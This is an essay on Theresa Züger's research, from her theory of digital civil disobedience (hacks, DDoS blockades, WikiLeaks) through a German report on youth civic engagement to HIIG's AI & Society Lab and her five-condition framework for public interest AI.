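# Theresa Züger: from research on digital civil disobedience to AI in the public interest

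## Education and doctoral research on digital civil disobedience, to 2017

Theresa Züger is a media scholar who wrote her doctorate on digital civil disobedience. She now works in Berlin for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), where she is in charge of research on AI, social values and social change, according to the institute's *Bio Theresa Züger*. HIIG studies how digital technology changes politics, law, work and everyday life, and treats exchange with the wider public as part of that research.

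Züger took her M.A. at the University of Cologne in theatre, film and television studies, German studies and philosophy. Her master's thesis already dealt with internet ethics and internet governance, according to the author's note in Haase and Züger (2015), *Hacktivismus = Cybercrime*. By November 2013 she was publishing from HIIG, where she wrote her dissertation. In February 2014 she was a visiting scholar at the Berkeley Center for New Media, and she ended the stay by organising a roundtable on protest at RightsCon, a conference on the internet and human rights. In her account of the roundtable, HIIG's *Demonstrate and Disobey* (2014), she complained that people who wanted to protest digitally had few options between ineffectual online gestures and criminal tactics, which explains much of her interest in the subject. Humboldt University in Berlin awarded her a doctorate in media studies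 in 2017. Her dissertation, listed among her publications in HIIG's *Theresa Züger, Dr*, is titled *Reload Disobedience*, with a German subtitle that translates as "civil disobedience in the age of digital media".

In these years Züger asked how to judge people who break the law through computers for political reasons. Criminal law treats such acts as computer crime. They might also count as civil disobedience, a concept political theorists have long used to debate when lawbreaking deserves something better than condemnation. But theorists developed that concept around sit-ins, marches and tax refusal, and it may not fit a blocked website or a leaked file.

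### Two accounts of civil disobedience

Much of the debate starts from the liberal account of the American philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually with the aim of changing a law or government policy. Züger (2015), in *Three Ways to Understanding Civil Disobedience in a Digitized World*, points out that Rawls was describing a nearly just society whose citizens have a duty to obey the law, so disobedience is an exception. The protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice and remains faithful to law in general, which for Rawls means accepting the penalty willingly.

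Robin Celikates, a political philosopher then at the University of Amsterdam, works in a different tradition, radical democratic theory. His minimal definition covers any intentionally unlawful, principled and collective act of protest that aims to change laws, policies or institutions. It does not require publicity, nonviolence or punishment. Züger brings publicity and nonviolence back at a second stage, when judging whether a particular act was justified. That judgment depends on how compatible the act was with democracy in its context and how democratically the protesters themselves acted.

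Celikates draws on Hannah Arendt, whose 1970 reflections on civil disobedience also guide Züger's *Re-thinking civil disobedience* (2013). For Arendt, civil disobedience develops when a significant number of citizens, though not necessarily a majority, conclude that the normal ways of opposing their government do not exist or are ignored. They must then act in public, together, and for the common good. Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay his taxes in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, does not meet Arendt's conditions because he followed his own conscience. In her view, conscience concerns only what a person can live with, and it becomes a political opinion when a group takes it up in public. Arendt even wanted to give disobedience a place in the institutions of government, for example through pressure groups.

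Züger sides with Arendt and Celikates partly because she wants to settle what civil disobedience is before asking whether a given case was legitimate, and the liberal list mixes the two questions. Another reason is her view of democracy. In a 2014 post for international lawyers, HIIG's *Civil disobedience. An international issue*, she describes disobedience as a democratic practice of contestation rather than a disturbance of a legal order beyond question. The liberal picture, in which citizens address their own state, also fits digital protest badly. One of her examples is Grey Tuesday, when 170 websites offered a remix album for download after the record company EMI had prohibited its distribution. The participants were protesting against a company and copyright doctrine. When protesters act across several jurisdictions at once, it is also unclear which law they are supposed to show fidelity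 to.

A drawback of this choice is that "compatible with democracy" does not give a judge or legislator anything to check, as Rawls's criteria do, at least until someone has argued through the particular case. Züger accepts this when she writes that no single judgement will fit every situation.

### The Bildschirmtext hack and the PayPal blockade

Bildschirmtext was an interactive videotext service of the West German post office, which customers could use to make payments. Wau Holland and Steffen Wernery, two founders of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, had found that it was insecure. They transferred 135,000 Deutschmarks from the account of a Hamburg bank to the club's account, returned the money a day later, and explained their actions publicly, including on the television news. Züger's workshop introduction gives the year as 1984, while *Sand in the Information Society Machine*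 (Züger, Milan and Tanczer, 2015) gives it as 1985.

The hack fits Rawls's criteria fairly well. It was nonviolent and politically motivated, and the hackers came forward to explain their breach of the law, which left them open to prosecution. It is weakest on publicity, because liberal theorists have traditionally expected protesters to notify the authorities in advance. Doing so would have defeated this protest, since the post office could have closed the security hole before anyone saw it. The hack also doesn't fit the requirement to appeal to the majority's sense of justice very well, because the hackers were presenting a technical fact about a service the majority was using.

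Celikates's definition fits the case more easily. The breach was deliberate, the principle was the security of other people's data, and the aim was to make an institution change its practices. "Collective" is a slight stretch for two named men, although Züger and colleagues treat the hack as an effort of the whole club. The hack was also compatible with democracy, because the hackers kept nothing for themselves and gave the public what it needed for an informed debate. Both accounts can therefore accept the case, but they differ over the secrecy that lasted until the money had moved. A strict Rawlsian has to ask whether it disqualifies the act altogether, while on the radical democratic account it is one factor among others.

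Anonymous, the loose activist collective that grew out of the 4chan forum, is a harder case. Its best-known tactic is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) action, in which many computers flood a server with requests so that ordinary visitors cannot reach the site. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of internet politics, defended such actions as a legitimate form of dissent, much like civil disobedience. He then considered the "PayPal 14", whom US prosecutors charged over a blockade of the payment company. By Züger's account, he found that the action met all but one of Rawls's conditions. Because the participants hid their identities, they did not accept the legal consequences and so showed no fidelity to law. Morozov therefore concluded that the blockade was not civil disobedience.

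Holland and Wernery pass this test and Anonymous fails it, which shows how much the liberal verdict can depend on whether protesters are identifiable. Züger leaves DDoS actions in a grey area even under the wide definition, but remarks that her objections would differ from Morozov's. She had already raised some of them in 2013, when she called the popular comparison with a sit-in tempting but weak. People at a sit-in are physically present and visible to other citizens, while someone who cannot load a website may never realise that a protest is going on.

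In *Digitale Dissidenz*, Züger (2017) notes that participants in a DDoS action in Germany risk up to three years in prison for computer sabotage. She adds that German law still treats even a physical sit-down blockade as criminal coercion, which she sees as a problem with the law more than with civil disobedience.

### WikiLeaks against Arendt's standard

The 2013 article applies the same two-stage method to WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents from anonymous sources. Züger focuses on one publication, the "Collateral Murder" video of April 2010, which showed US forces killing civilians, and checks it against each point of the minimal definition.

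The condition of illegality is hard to apply, because the person who broke the law was the source, Chelsea Manning. WikiLeaks, as a publisher, could invoke the First Amendment, as newspapers had in the Pentagon Papers case. For collectivity, Züger counts the source, the WikiLeaks team and the platform together, and adds the donors, whose gifts peaked at 800,000 euros between November 2010 and January 2011. The remaining conditions are easier to meet, because WikiLeaks professed public principles, such as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and wanted to change policy. She concludes that publishing the video was civil disobedience. However, the donations are weak evidence of collectivity, because giving money to an organisation is lawful and fairly easy, and does not make the donor a party to a breach of secrecy.

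Züger also has two doubts about whether the act was legitimate. The first is that WikiLeaks sought publicity for its material, but outsiders could not see how it was organised or how it handled what it received. Arendt had distinguished criminals from civil disobedients by the fact that criminals avoid the public eye. The second is that Julian Assange, the founder, dominated the views and decisions of a supposedly collective project. Arendt thought civil disobedience should put the cause ahead of individual heroes.

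The objection to secrecy is weaker than the objection to a single decision-maker, because a leaking platform has to keep some secrets to protect its sources, but protecting them does not require that one man decide. Züger herself asks whether government secrecy might justify a looser standard of publicity, and whether Arendt would draw the same line today, but she leaves both questions open. She concludes only that theory must adjust to digital conditions, and that movements that attack secretive governments would do well to keep to the principles they fight for.

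Züger was firmer about what states owe whistleblowers. In the 2014 post for international lawyers, she raised for discussion a European right of asylum and an international arbitration board, an idea that Edward Snowden and the former MI5 employee Annie Machon had promoted. The board would be independent of national law and give each case a fair public hearing. She thought general rules came too late for Snowden because his asylum had become a question of foreign policy.

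### Seven points of friction

Züger set out her position most fully during her doctoral years in a 2015 article with Stefania Milan, who taught new media at the University of Amsterdam, and Leonie Tanczer, then a doctoral candidate in Belfast. They borrow the idea of "friction" from Anna Tsing, who uses it to mean the tension and new arrangements that come out of practical encounters, and they do not use it as a synonym for resistance. They find seven points where digital practice creates friction with the inherited concept of civil disobedience: semiotics, automatisation, individuality versus collectivity, new formations of action, anonymity, publicity and asymmetry.

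The history of website blockades shows automatisation most clearly. On 21 December 1995, thousands of people protesting against French nuclear tests repeatedly reloaded ten websites until they became unavailable. In 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of artists and activists in the United States who supported the Zapatista movement in Mexico, launched FloodNet, a small program that automated the reloading. Critics object that such tools invite impulsive participation, and that when software acts for the protester, the protest starts to lose the intention and principle that make an act civil disobedience. Züger and colleagues answer that no outsider can determine a participant's intention objectively. They also reject the comparison with "clicktivism", the easy and safe activism of clicking a like button, because the law treats such distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) actions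 as serious crimes. They concede that constant use makes a tactic less effective, and that a protest loses its own message when it looks like every other protest.

Their reply about intention also creates a problem for defenders of a DDoS action if nobody can establish intention from outside, because the definition they adopt includes it. Defenders would find it as hard to show that the action meets the definition as critics would to show that it doesn't. A severe penalty shows that taking part was risky, but not that the participants knew it was.

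The tension between individual and collective action goes back to Arendt's case against Thoreau. A hacker can write and launch a program alone, so on a strict reading of Arendt the hacker's act cannot be civil disobedience. Züger and colleagues, following Kalla, reply that an act by one person can still qualify if it is done on behalf of a public and collective interest rather than out of pure self-interest. They acknowledge the difficulty that a person may sincerely believe a private grievance is a common cause.

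This departs from the 2013 article, which reported Arendt's view that a single person cannot practise civil disobedience and did not dispute it. Aaron Swartz's case may help explain the change, since a theory that requires a group would exclude it. US authorities threatened him with 35 years in prison and a fine of one million dollars for downloading four million research articles. HIIG's *Disobey 2.0* (2014), a post in which Züger introduced her doctoral project, opens with his case. She classes it among the principled breaches of law that a theory of digital disobedience should be able to recognise.

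Züger and her two co-authors also address the general form of Morozov's objection to anonymity. Liberal theorists treat accepting punishment as decisive for the legitimacy of civil disobedience, and other critics add that people who hide their names escape accountability. In reply to the liberal theorists, the three cite Arendt, who thought it unfortunate that people take self-sacrifice as proof of serious concern, because single-minded fanaticism is usually the mark of a crackpot. Where penalties are unjust or disproportionate, anonymity may be a protester's only protection. It can also shift attention from the person to the action, which is close to what Arendt wanted and what WikiLeaks under Assange had failed to do.

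Züger and colleagues take the accountability objection more seriously, but as a question of strategy. Anyone can claim to act for Anonymous, and observers believe that most of its influential attacks had no input from the wider community. The collective was also harmed from within when a member known as Sabu cooperated with the FBI. Activists themselves disagree about these issues, and members of the Electronic Disturbance Theater made a point of using their real names. Züger and colleagues conclude that in many cases anonymity does not weaken the justification for an act but does make public trust harder to win.

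### The dispute with the German federal police

Asymmetry, the last friction on the list, is the gap between what activists intend and what the authorities perceive. A member of the Electronic Disturbance Theater told Tanczer that governments had responded to its actions as they would to a bomb. Züger encountered the same gap in February 2015, when the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, published a study of "hacktivists", people who use hacking for political ends. The study drew on a literature review, 78 cases from police files and a meeting of experts. Züger and Adrian Haase, a lawyer and fellow doctoral candidate at HIIG, replied within days on a security policy blog, and netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights, republished the reply on 27 February.

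Haase and Züger began by noting that the BKA described hacktivism as nothing more than activism in digital form but also classed it as cybercrime. They argued that this implies either that activism is a crime or that it becomes one as soon as people practise it online. They worried that lawful forms of digital protest, such as satirical websites or mass protest emails, could fall under suspicion, and that people could stay away from them out of fear.

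Haase and Züger's criticism of the study's evidence is more damaging than their criticism of its logic. The BKA published its experts' guess that most hacktivists belonged to Islamic or Islamist groups, although its own cases did not support this. It admitted that most of those cases had caused little or no measurable economic damage, but then quoted figures from the security company Kaspersky Lab of 1.82 million euros per attack on a large firm and 70,000 euros on a smaller one. Those figures were for major cyberattacks with no political dimension. The BKA also counted the cost of repairing security holes as damage, which Haase and Züger likened to charging a burglar for the faulty alarm that had let him in. The study gave no conviction figures, so a reader could not tell how many of the 78 cases a court had found to be crimes.

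Haase and Züger acknowledged that the BKA had separated hacktivism from terrorism and cyberwar, and that a police force looking at police files will naturally find offences. In July 2014 they had sought better data by asking senior public prosecutors in the German states about relevant investigations, but received nothing usable. Füllgraf's *Hacktivisten* later reported the results of an online survey through which the BKA tried to find cases missing from its files. Haase and Züger wrote about the BKA again in two articles for netzpolitik.org in 2016, *Mit dem BKA ins hacktivistische Dunkelfeld* ("With the BKA into the hacktivist dark field") and *BKA: "Den Hacker gibt es nicht. Wir sollten ihn erfinden."* ("The hacker does not exist. We should invent him.").

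### Three workshops and the Cambridge chapter

Züger organised three workshops, titled "Civil Disobedience Beyond the State", with Celikates and Annette Zimmermann of the University of Oxford. The first, in Amsterdam on 30 and 31 October 2014, covered globalisation and digitalisation. According to HIIG's *Civil Disobedience Beyond the State*, Züger chaired the session on digital forms, with Milan and the activist Jacob Appelbaum as speakers. The second, in Berlin on 8 and 9 May 2015, dealt with Anonymous and whistleblowing. HIIG's *Civil Disobedience Beyond the State II* (2015) lists a public lecture by Gabriella Coleman, the anthropologist who had written the standard book on Anonymous. The last took place at Nuffield College, Oxford, on 25 and 26 November 2015. HIIG's *Civil Disobedience Beyond the State III* (2015) lists speakers who mostly addressed global justice and migration, including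 whether non-citizens may practise civil disobedience at all.

At the Berlin meeting, two thinkers challenged Züger's position from different sides. William Scheuerman, a political theorist at Indiana University, defended the liberal idea that civil disobedience expresses fidelity to the rule of law. Geoffroy de Lagasnerie, a French philosopher, argued that Assange, Manning and Snowden stood for a new form of political action that needed its own theory, which would make it a mistake to stretch the old concept to fit them. Züger answered that "hacktivism" and "whistleblowing" do not always involve breaking a law, and that neither term has a comparable tradition of thought for judging lawbreaking from a democratic point of view. She also saw the dispute over the definition of civil disobedience as an advantage, because it keeps the public debating what protesters may do.

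Scheuerman went on to edit *The Cambridge Companion to Civil Disobedience*. In his introduction, *Why once again civil disobedience* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he wrote that it was unclear, at first glance, whether concepts designed for lawbreaking on the street could apply to digital lawbreaking. He gave that subject to Züger, who had by then moved on to research on AI. Her earlier articles had asked what changes when disobedience becomes digital, but in her chapter, *Coding Resistance* (Züger, 2021), she doubts that the adjective will remain useful for long. Acts of disobedience depend on technology to different degrees and combine people and machines in different ways, and the label "digital" becomes less informative as daily life comes to rely on computers without anyone noticing. She argues that people still use the word in public debate partly to mark action they find less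 familiar, less valid or even less real.

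## From civic engagement research to the AI & Society Lab, 2018 to 2023

After her doctorate, Züger turned from civil disobedience to volunteering. From late 2018 she ran the secretariat of a German government report on young people's civic engagement in the digital age, which was delivered in January 2020. In the same month HIIG founded the AI & Society Lab, which Züger has led from the start.

### The Third Engagement Report

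In March 2009 the Bundestag asked the federal government to deliver a scientific report on civic engagement every parliamentary term. A new independent commission writes each report, and the government adds a response. The first report dealt with companies and the second with demographic change. For the third, Franziska Giffey, then minister for family affairs, appointed nine experts. They started work on 8 November 2018, according to the Bundesregierung's *Dritter Engagementbericht* (2020).

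Jeanette Hofmann, a professor of internet politics and a research director at HIIG, chaired the commission. The other members were Christoph Bieber, who works on ethics in politics; Michael Hüther, who directs the German Economic Institute in Cologne; the media sociologist Sascha Dickel; the communication scholar Martin Emmer; the design researcher Gesche Joost; and the education specialists Cathleen Grunert, Heinz Reinders and Wibke Riekmann. Züger's secretariat at HIIG had three other researchers and a few student assistants. It organised the drafting between the commission's ten meetings, and its staff co-wrote several chapters.

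Hofmann credited the secretariat with the idea of regularly inviting practitioners. They included Jean Peters, an activist from the Peng! collective, and Ingo Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org, which had published Züger's replies to the federal police. The secretariat also proposed a day of discussion with young volunteers. Thirteen came to Berlin on 2 July 2019, from groups as different as the youth fire brigade and Jugend hackt, a programme for young programmers. HIIG's position paper *Es geht um die Welt* (2019) ("It's about the world") contains their demands and a foreword by Hofmann and Züger.

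Züger wrote the opening chapter of the report with Hofmann, Bieber and Hüther. They took their definition of civic engagement from a 2002 parliamentary inquiry, which had described it as voluntary, public, community-based, directed at the common good and not aimed at material gain. *Third Civic Engagement Report*, the official English summary by Hofmann, Züger and colleagues, also defines "uncivil engagement" as activity that conflicts with the constitution and the legal order. Taken literally, this would mean that the blockades and leaks from Züger's doctoral research count as uncivil. The full text mentions further criteria, such as readiness to use violence and a group's internal organisation, which are closer to how she had judged disobedience.

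### The youth survey

Existing studies contained little on how young people use digital media for their engagement, so the commission designed its own survey. Interviewers from the IFAK institute spoke in person to 1,006 people aged 14 to 28 and paid them five euros each. They used quotas for sex, age, region and size of municipality so that the sample matched the population in those respects.

They also recruited more equal numbers of people from the three main levels of schooling than a proportional sample would have included, which made comparisons between the levels more precise. The commission then weighted the responses to correct this imbalance in the overall figures. Among respondents who had finished school, those with the lowest certificate or none had a weight of 0.62, and those qualified for higher education had a weight of 1.38.

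Of all respondents, 63.7 per cent had worked for a social cause in the previous twelve months. Of these, 64.2 per cent did so in clubs and associations, 30.3 per cent in informal groups and 21.9 per cent in groups organised online. Hofmann and colleagues classed 43.2 per cent of the engaged as "digitally involved", but this includes 26.1 per cent who used digital media for only part of their engagement. Another 14.4 per cent worked predominantly through digital media, and 2.7 per cent entirely. The data fit the commission's view that digital engagement adds to older forms without replacing them.

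Of the civically engaged, 28.7 per cent gave the lack of a suitable opportunity nearby as a reason for using the internet. About 29 per cent wanted to improve the digital world itself, for example through data protection or work against hate speech. The commission took this as a sign that digitalisation had become a cause in its own right.

The least encouraging result concerned education. In the highest school track 73.2 per cent were engaged, compared with 61.1 per cent in the middle track and 47.2 per cent in the lowest. With roughly 300 or more people in each group, a gap of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also appeared online. Young people in the highest and lowest tracks hardly differed in their general use of media, but 33.7 per cent of those in the highest track commented on political and social posts, compared with 18.6 per cent in the lowest. Owning a smartphone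 is evidently not enough to bring people into politics. The Bundesregierung's *Vierter Engagementbericht*, the next report in the series, deals with the often invisible obstacles that keep less privileged groups from taking part.

The survey is also relevant to the older complaint that online activism is too easy to count as real activism, which Züger and her co-authors had rejected in the case of website blockades. Among respondents who did not describe themselves as engaged at all, 21.4 per cent shared political or social posts at least several times a month. The commission suggested that some young people underestimate their own influence. It is just as possible that they correctly see sharing a post as conversation rather than engagement.

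In its response, the German federal government agreed that civil society should help shape digitalisation alongside the state and private companies, but it promised little else. It said that not commenting on a finding meant neither approval nor rejection, and that any new measure had to fit within existing budgets.

### Volunteering on platforms

Züger's second chapter, written with Bieber, Hofmann and Lorenz Grünewald-Schukalla of the secretariat, brought her closer to her later subject. The four asked whether civic engagement was undergoing "platformisation", that is, coming to depend on digital services that connect people and organisations, usually through algorithms.

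Their analysis begins with network effects. A platform becomes more valuable as more people join, so a large one is hard to displace, and a charity that dislikes Facebook's business model cannot easily give up Facebook's audience. The operator also decides what users see and on what terms they take part, and very few platforms, commercial or charitable, give members an effective say in those terms. The four authors therefore reject the idea that a platform is a neutral go-between. Following the political scientists Rahman and Thelen, they add that regulation is often unpopular because people like the services and have built their daily lives around them.

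The best evidence for this dependence comes from organisations that had banned American messaging services on data protection grounds. Some volunteers switched to Signal or Threema and accepted a smaller reach. Others set up unofficial Instagram accounts that nobody could trace to the organisation, or used WhatsApp on their private phones. In the youth survey, 75.9 per cent said they used WhatsApp for organising. The authors concede that nobody had yet studied how far charities change their message to suit a platform's ranking, though researchers had studied this for the news media.

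In 2019 Germany had about 30 platforms made specially for civic engagement that matched volunteers with projects. Most of the sector was reluctant to make money from user data, which left the platforms with a financing problem. The founders of one, vostel.de, applied for charitable status, but the authorities considered matching volunteers with projects too indirect a charitable purpose. The founders paid the costs themselves for two years and then adopted a commercial model. Change.org's American parent company, by contrast, analysed the data of people who signed petitions and sold the results, and in 2016 German digital rights campaigners gave Change.org a "Big Brother Award", their prize for bad practice. Change.org then set up a German association financed by donations, although data on signatories still went to the parent company.

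Züger and her co-authors thought that caution about data also had a drawback, because charities rarely evaluated the information they already held and so missed chances to see which of their measures worked. As a counterexample they cite CorrelAid, an association whose 950 volunteer analysts evaluated charities' data free of charge. They also cite FragDenStaat, a website that helps citizens request documents from public authorities and deliberately keeps little data about its users. They call it a "public interest tech" project. Züger would soon head a research group with a similar name, on AI in the public interest.

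The chapter is more critical of how the charitable platforms handle responsibility. The authors read the terms and conditions of ten donation and crowdfunding sites and found that the sites generally disclaimed any part in the contract between donor and recipient. Most checked projects before listing them, but only betterplace.org and Spacehive later checked whether the money went to the stated purpose. The authors wanted operators and users to share responsibility, but did not work out who would be liable for what.

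They found no single "platform logic" and hoped that the variety of large and small platforms would last. Their own account of network effects gives a reason to expect that it would not, so they added that the outcome would depend on law and funding.

### From platforms to algorithms

In 2019, while the commission was still at work, Züger took part in a workshop on diversity in news recommendation at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. News recommenders are programs that select articles for each reader, often based on earlier clicks. Making them offer diverse news takes more than programming skill, because someone must first decide what diversity means, for instance a range of topics or a range of political opinions. *Diversity in news recommender systems*, the manifesto that followed in 2021, has 22 authors. HIIG lists Züger among them, along with Wolfgang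 Schulz, a research director at the institute.

According to HIIG, she had also developed and managed the Media Policy Lab for the media regulator of Berlin and Brandenburg, a project that connected researchers working on the regulation of intermediaries. In the platform chapter, she and her co-authors discuss a proposal for such regulation, a draft treaty between the German states that would make large platforms disclose how their algorithms select content.

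Her first listed talks on AI date from the same period. On 8 March 2019 she spoke in Sydney at a Goethe-Institut symposium on the relevance of culture in the age of AI. She still lectured on her earlier subject, digital disobedience, at the Technical University of Berlin on 28 January 2020, a week after the commission delivered its report. The title of an interview she gave later that year is the closest thing to a statement of what interested her in the new field: "KI stellt uns nicht nur vor technische Fragen, sondern auch vor gesellschaftliche" ("AI confronts us with social questions as well as technical ones").

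### The AI & Society Lab

HIIG said it founded the Lab because AI had become a large part of daily life and would keep raising new questions for society. The pandemic had forced the institute to postpone the launch party, so Schulz and Züger introduced the Lab in a blog post on 24 March, HIIG's *5 Questions for the AI & Society Lab* (2020). Daniela Dicks, for a time the Lab's co-head and spokesperson, wrote the German counterpart, *5 Fragen an das AI & Society Lab* (2020). Some of the research around the Lab had its own funding. For example, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for the Public Interest AI research group, which Züger led alongside the Lab.

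The institute placed the Lab between academia, industry and civil society. The Lab's central question, according to HIIG's current description, *AI & Society Lab*, is how to design, use and regulate AI systems in line with democratic principles, human rights and the values of society. HIIG calls AI "socio-technical", meaning that people design these systems within particular values, norms and political conditions, and that the systems then reflect those conditions. Züger and her co-authors had written something similar about platforms, where a ranking rule or a like button encourages some uses and discourages others. The idea also explains the Lab's working method. If designing an AI system involves choices about values, engineers have no special authority over all of them, and there is reason to involve the people the system will affect.

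The Lab's first events followed this method. HIIG wanted different interest groups to discuss AI through practical examples, and on 24 August 2020 it held a "Pop-Up Lab" on automated tools in human resources, which employers use to sort applications or rank candidates. A program that learns from a company's past hiring can repeat the preferences behind it, even if nobody intended this, so the organisers put a question mark after "Inclusive AI" in the title.

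The Lab also held a roundtable on inclusive AI on 10 September with the European Commission's representation in Germany. It was the second of four that year, and the others dealt with connected devices, sustainability, and women in AI. The last of them, on 13 October, led to a position paper, *Diversity as a Future Factor*, with ideas and demands for bringing more women into the design and development of AI. Twenty people from research, business, politics and civil society contributed. Such a paper can show what informed people from several fields agree to ask for, but not how often AI teams exclude women or which remedy would work.

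On 1 September 2021 the AI & Society Lab invited people to an "edit-a-thon", a joint writing session, for the *Intersectional AI Toolkit*. Its partners for the event were Motif, netzforma* and SUPERRR. Intersectional approaches look at how disadvantages, such as those based on gender and origin, combine.

### Explaining automated decisions

In 2021 the Lab also ran a research clinic on explaining automated decisions, and in 2022 thirteen authors, including Züger, Schulz, Dicks and Hadi Asghari, published a primer, *What to explain when explaining is difficult*. Züger was then developing her framework for public interest AI with Asghari. The primer's subtitle combines terms from computer science and law. "XAI", or explainable AI, refers to methods that show why a model produced a certain result. "Meaningful information" comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles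 people to such information about the logic behind certain automated decisions.

A technically correct explanation can still fail the legal test. A bank could give a rejected loan applicant the exact weight of every variable in its model and still leave the applicant unsure what to correct or whether to object. An explanation therefore has to suit the person who receives it, and computer scientists need help from other disciplines to find out what that person can use.

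Züger took the same problem to wider audiences. In December 2021 she joined a panel on how to teach the public about AI, at the opening of a German centre for trustworthy AI. In a project called "Artificial intelligence, explained in human terms", the Lab then developed its explanations with the people meant to understand them. It held two workshops in September and October 2022 and a hackathon in February 2023, and in September 2023 visitors could explore two explanatory models. With help from citizens and experts, the project produced the AI Compass, a card game about AI systems already in use. It also produced an open-source application that shows people how face recognition works and where it fails.

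Züger continued to work on women in technology through an international project, Women* in Tech. In 2023 she wrote position papers on Ecuador, Cambodia and Mexico with her colleagues Spitz and Mosene, joined by Vilchez for Ecuador. On 24 May that year, she spoke at the Mexican Ministry of Economy about how AI could serve gender equality.

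## The Public Interest AI research group and the framework written with Hadi Asghari

The Public Interest AI research group, led by Züger and funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, worked at HIIG from October 2020 to September 2024. Governments had made AI for the common good a goal of their strategies, but it was unclear how to pursue that goal or check whether a system met it. According to HIIG's *Public Interest AI*, the group wanted a concept with a sound theoretical basis that developers could also use.

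Hadi Asghari, who wrote the group's main theoretical work with Züger, had a more technical background. He was a software engineer and entrepreneur in Tehran before taking his doctorate at TU Delft with a thesis on security metrics for public policy. In 2016 he was a visiting researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to HIIG's *Hadi Asghari, Dr*. The group also had three doctoral researchers. Freya Hewett worked on the automatic simplification of German texts, Sami Nenno on software for fact-checkers, and Judith Faßbender on how people can take part in governing data projects. Jakob Stolberg-Larsen, a researcher who has since left, wrote a 2022 conference paper with Asghari and Züger on using incomplete data from volunteers to estimate how accessible a region is.

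### Why the public interest

Züger and Asghari published their framework in *AI for the public* (2022), an article in the journal *AI & Society*. It begins by criticising AI ethics. Many organisations had issued guidelines by then, and these largely shared values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. But the guidelines made engineers mostly responsible for building the right values into their products, and seldom addressed whether anyone should use AI for the task at all. Züger and Asghari criticise "AI for good" more strongly. They think people apply that label too quickly and often publish little about the project behind it.

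Their alternative comes from public interest theory, the political and legal thought about what it means to serve a whole community. The philosopher Virginia Held examined whether a formula, such as whatever most people want, could define the public interest. She concluded that a community has to settle it case by case, which requires a political system with a method for deciding between rival claims. Barry Bozeman, who writes on public policy and management, defines it as whatever best helps a community to survive and live well in the long run, and adds that the answer can change even within a single case. Züger and Asghari take such a method from the pragmatist John Dewey, who thought citizens could find a shared interest if they argued with open minds and were prepared to change their preferences.

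Züger and Asghari take their emphasis on equality from the legal scholar Mike Feintuck. British and American institutions have invoked the public interest for different purposes, from protecting private property against the Crown in the seventeenth century to opposing dominant companies in the twentieth. Feintuck identifies equality of citizenship as the principle behind these uses. Since AI systems also affect people who are not citizens, Züger and Asghari extend this equality to all human beings, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

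Critics have called the public interest too vague to be useful since at least 1908. Züger and Asghari reply that vagueness is a weak reason to give up a political concept, because vagueness lets each generation redefine it. People don't give up on justice or democracy just because no society has fully achieved them. This is a fair reply to the charge of uselessness, but it is also easy to claim falsely to meet a vague standard, which is the practical reason for having conditions.

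### The five conditions

The first condition is a public justification. Anyone who wants to build a system must explain to fellow citizens how it would improve matters and why it is better than the alternatives. The reasons must rest on something the public already shares, such as constitutional rights, and profit cannot be the main purpose. Some economists count profitability as a contribution to the public interest, but Züger and Asghari point to market failures such as monopoly pricing and pollution. They do not restrict public interest AI to the state, and mention non-profit companies and commons as other ways to fund it.

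The second condition, equality, requires more than the absence of bias. Züger and Asghari give the example of Facebook's news feed. An algorithm that showed every group equal amounts of misinformation and manipulative advertising would be technically unbiased, but it would do nothing for equality between users, advertisers and the platform. The condition also covers human rights, access without barriers, and fairness to future generations, who have to live with the environmental harm.

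The third element is deliberation or co-design. A team of developers, however skilled or diverse, cannot determine the public interest by itself, because the public interest is by definition something the public has to work out. The team must therefore identify the relevant public, which includes the users, the people whose data trained the system and everyone affected by its decisions. For a program that forecasts city traffic, this public includes both the planners and the road users who could lose out from a new street plan. The team can consult them through surveys, interviews or town hall meetings. Züger and Asghari also warn of "participation washing", in which a company makes a show of consulting people but ignores their recommendations.

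The remaining two conditions are technical safeguards and openness to validation. Safeguards cover the quality of data and results, privacy, and system safety and security. Openness to validation means outsiders have enough documentation to compare the results with the original justification, and citizens can reach someone with the power to change the system or end its use. Open-source code is one ideal form of this openness. A team that cannot publish its code or data, for example for privacy reasons, should justify withholding them and offer another way to check its work.

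The conditions depend on one another. If a program intrudes on people's privacy and predicts poorly, it also loses its public justification, because people get nothing in return for the intrusion.

### SyRI and Project Connect

The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs used SyRI, short for "system risk indicator", from 2014 to 2019 on behalf of other public bodies. The program combined many data sources to detect benefit and tax fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Several NGOs sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered an immediate stop because SyRI violated the right to private and family life.

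Neither the judges nor the plaintiffs disputed that detecting fraud is a public purpose. On Züger and Asghari's reading, SyRI still fails the first condition because it failed to detect fraud and so infringed privacy for no public benefit. It fails on equality because officials aimed it at poor neighbourhoods, a choice that did not follow from the technical design. On deliberation, both houses of parliament passed the scheme after a short discussion, but the ministry did not involve citizens or civil society organisations. Little is known about the safeguards because the ministry disclosed few technical details, though the Dutch data protection authority had raised serious concerns about privacy. The system was also hardly open to validation. The government argued that fraudsters could exploit published details, but the court disagreed.

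Parliament's vote to approve SyRI deserves more attention than Züger and Asghari give it, because on a simple view of democracy it meant the public had already decided. Their framework requires more than a legislature's approval, since developers cannot learn from a vote what the people under investigation would have said about the design.

UNICEF's Project Connect maps schools and their internet access. It uses a neural network to search satellite images for buildings that look like schools. At the time of the article, it had added the accurate locations of 23,100 schools in eight countries, including Kenya, Honduras and Kazakhstan. The project's justification is better access to education, and Züger and Asghari accept AI as a reasonable means because other ways of surveying so much land would take more resources. The project serves equality by giving governments and network operators the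 data they need to connect schools. Its safeguards include a policy on children's data and expert mappers who check the results. Others can validate it using an open-source tool, an open dataset and a peer-reviewed paper, and the team answered Züger and Asghari's questions immediately.

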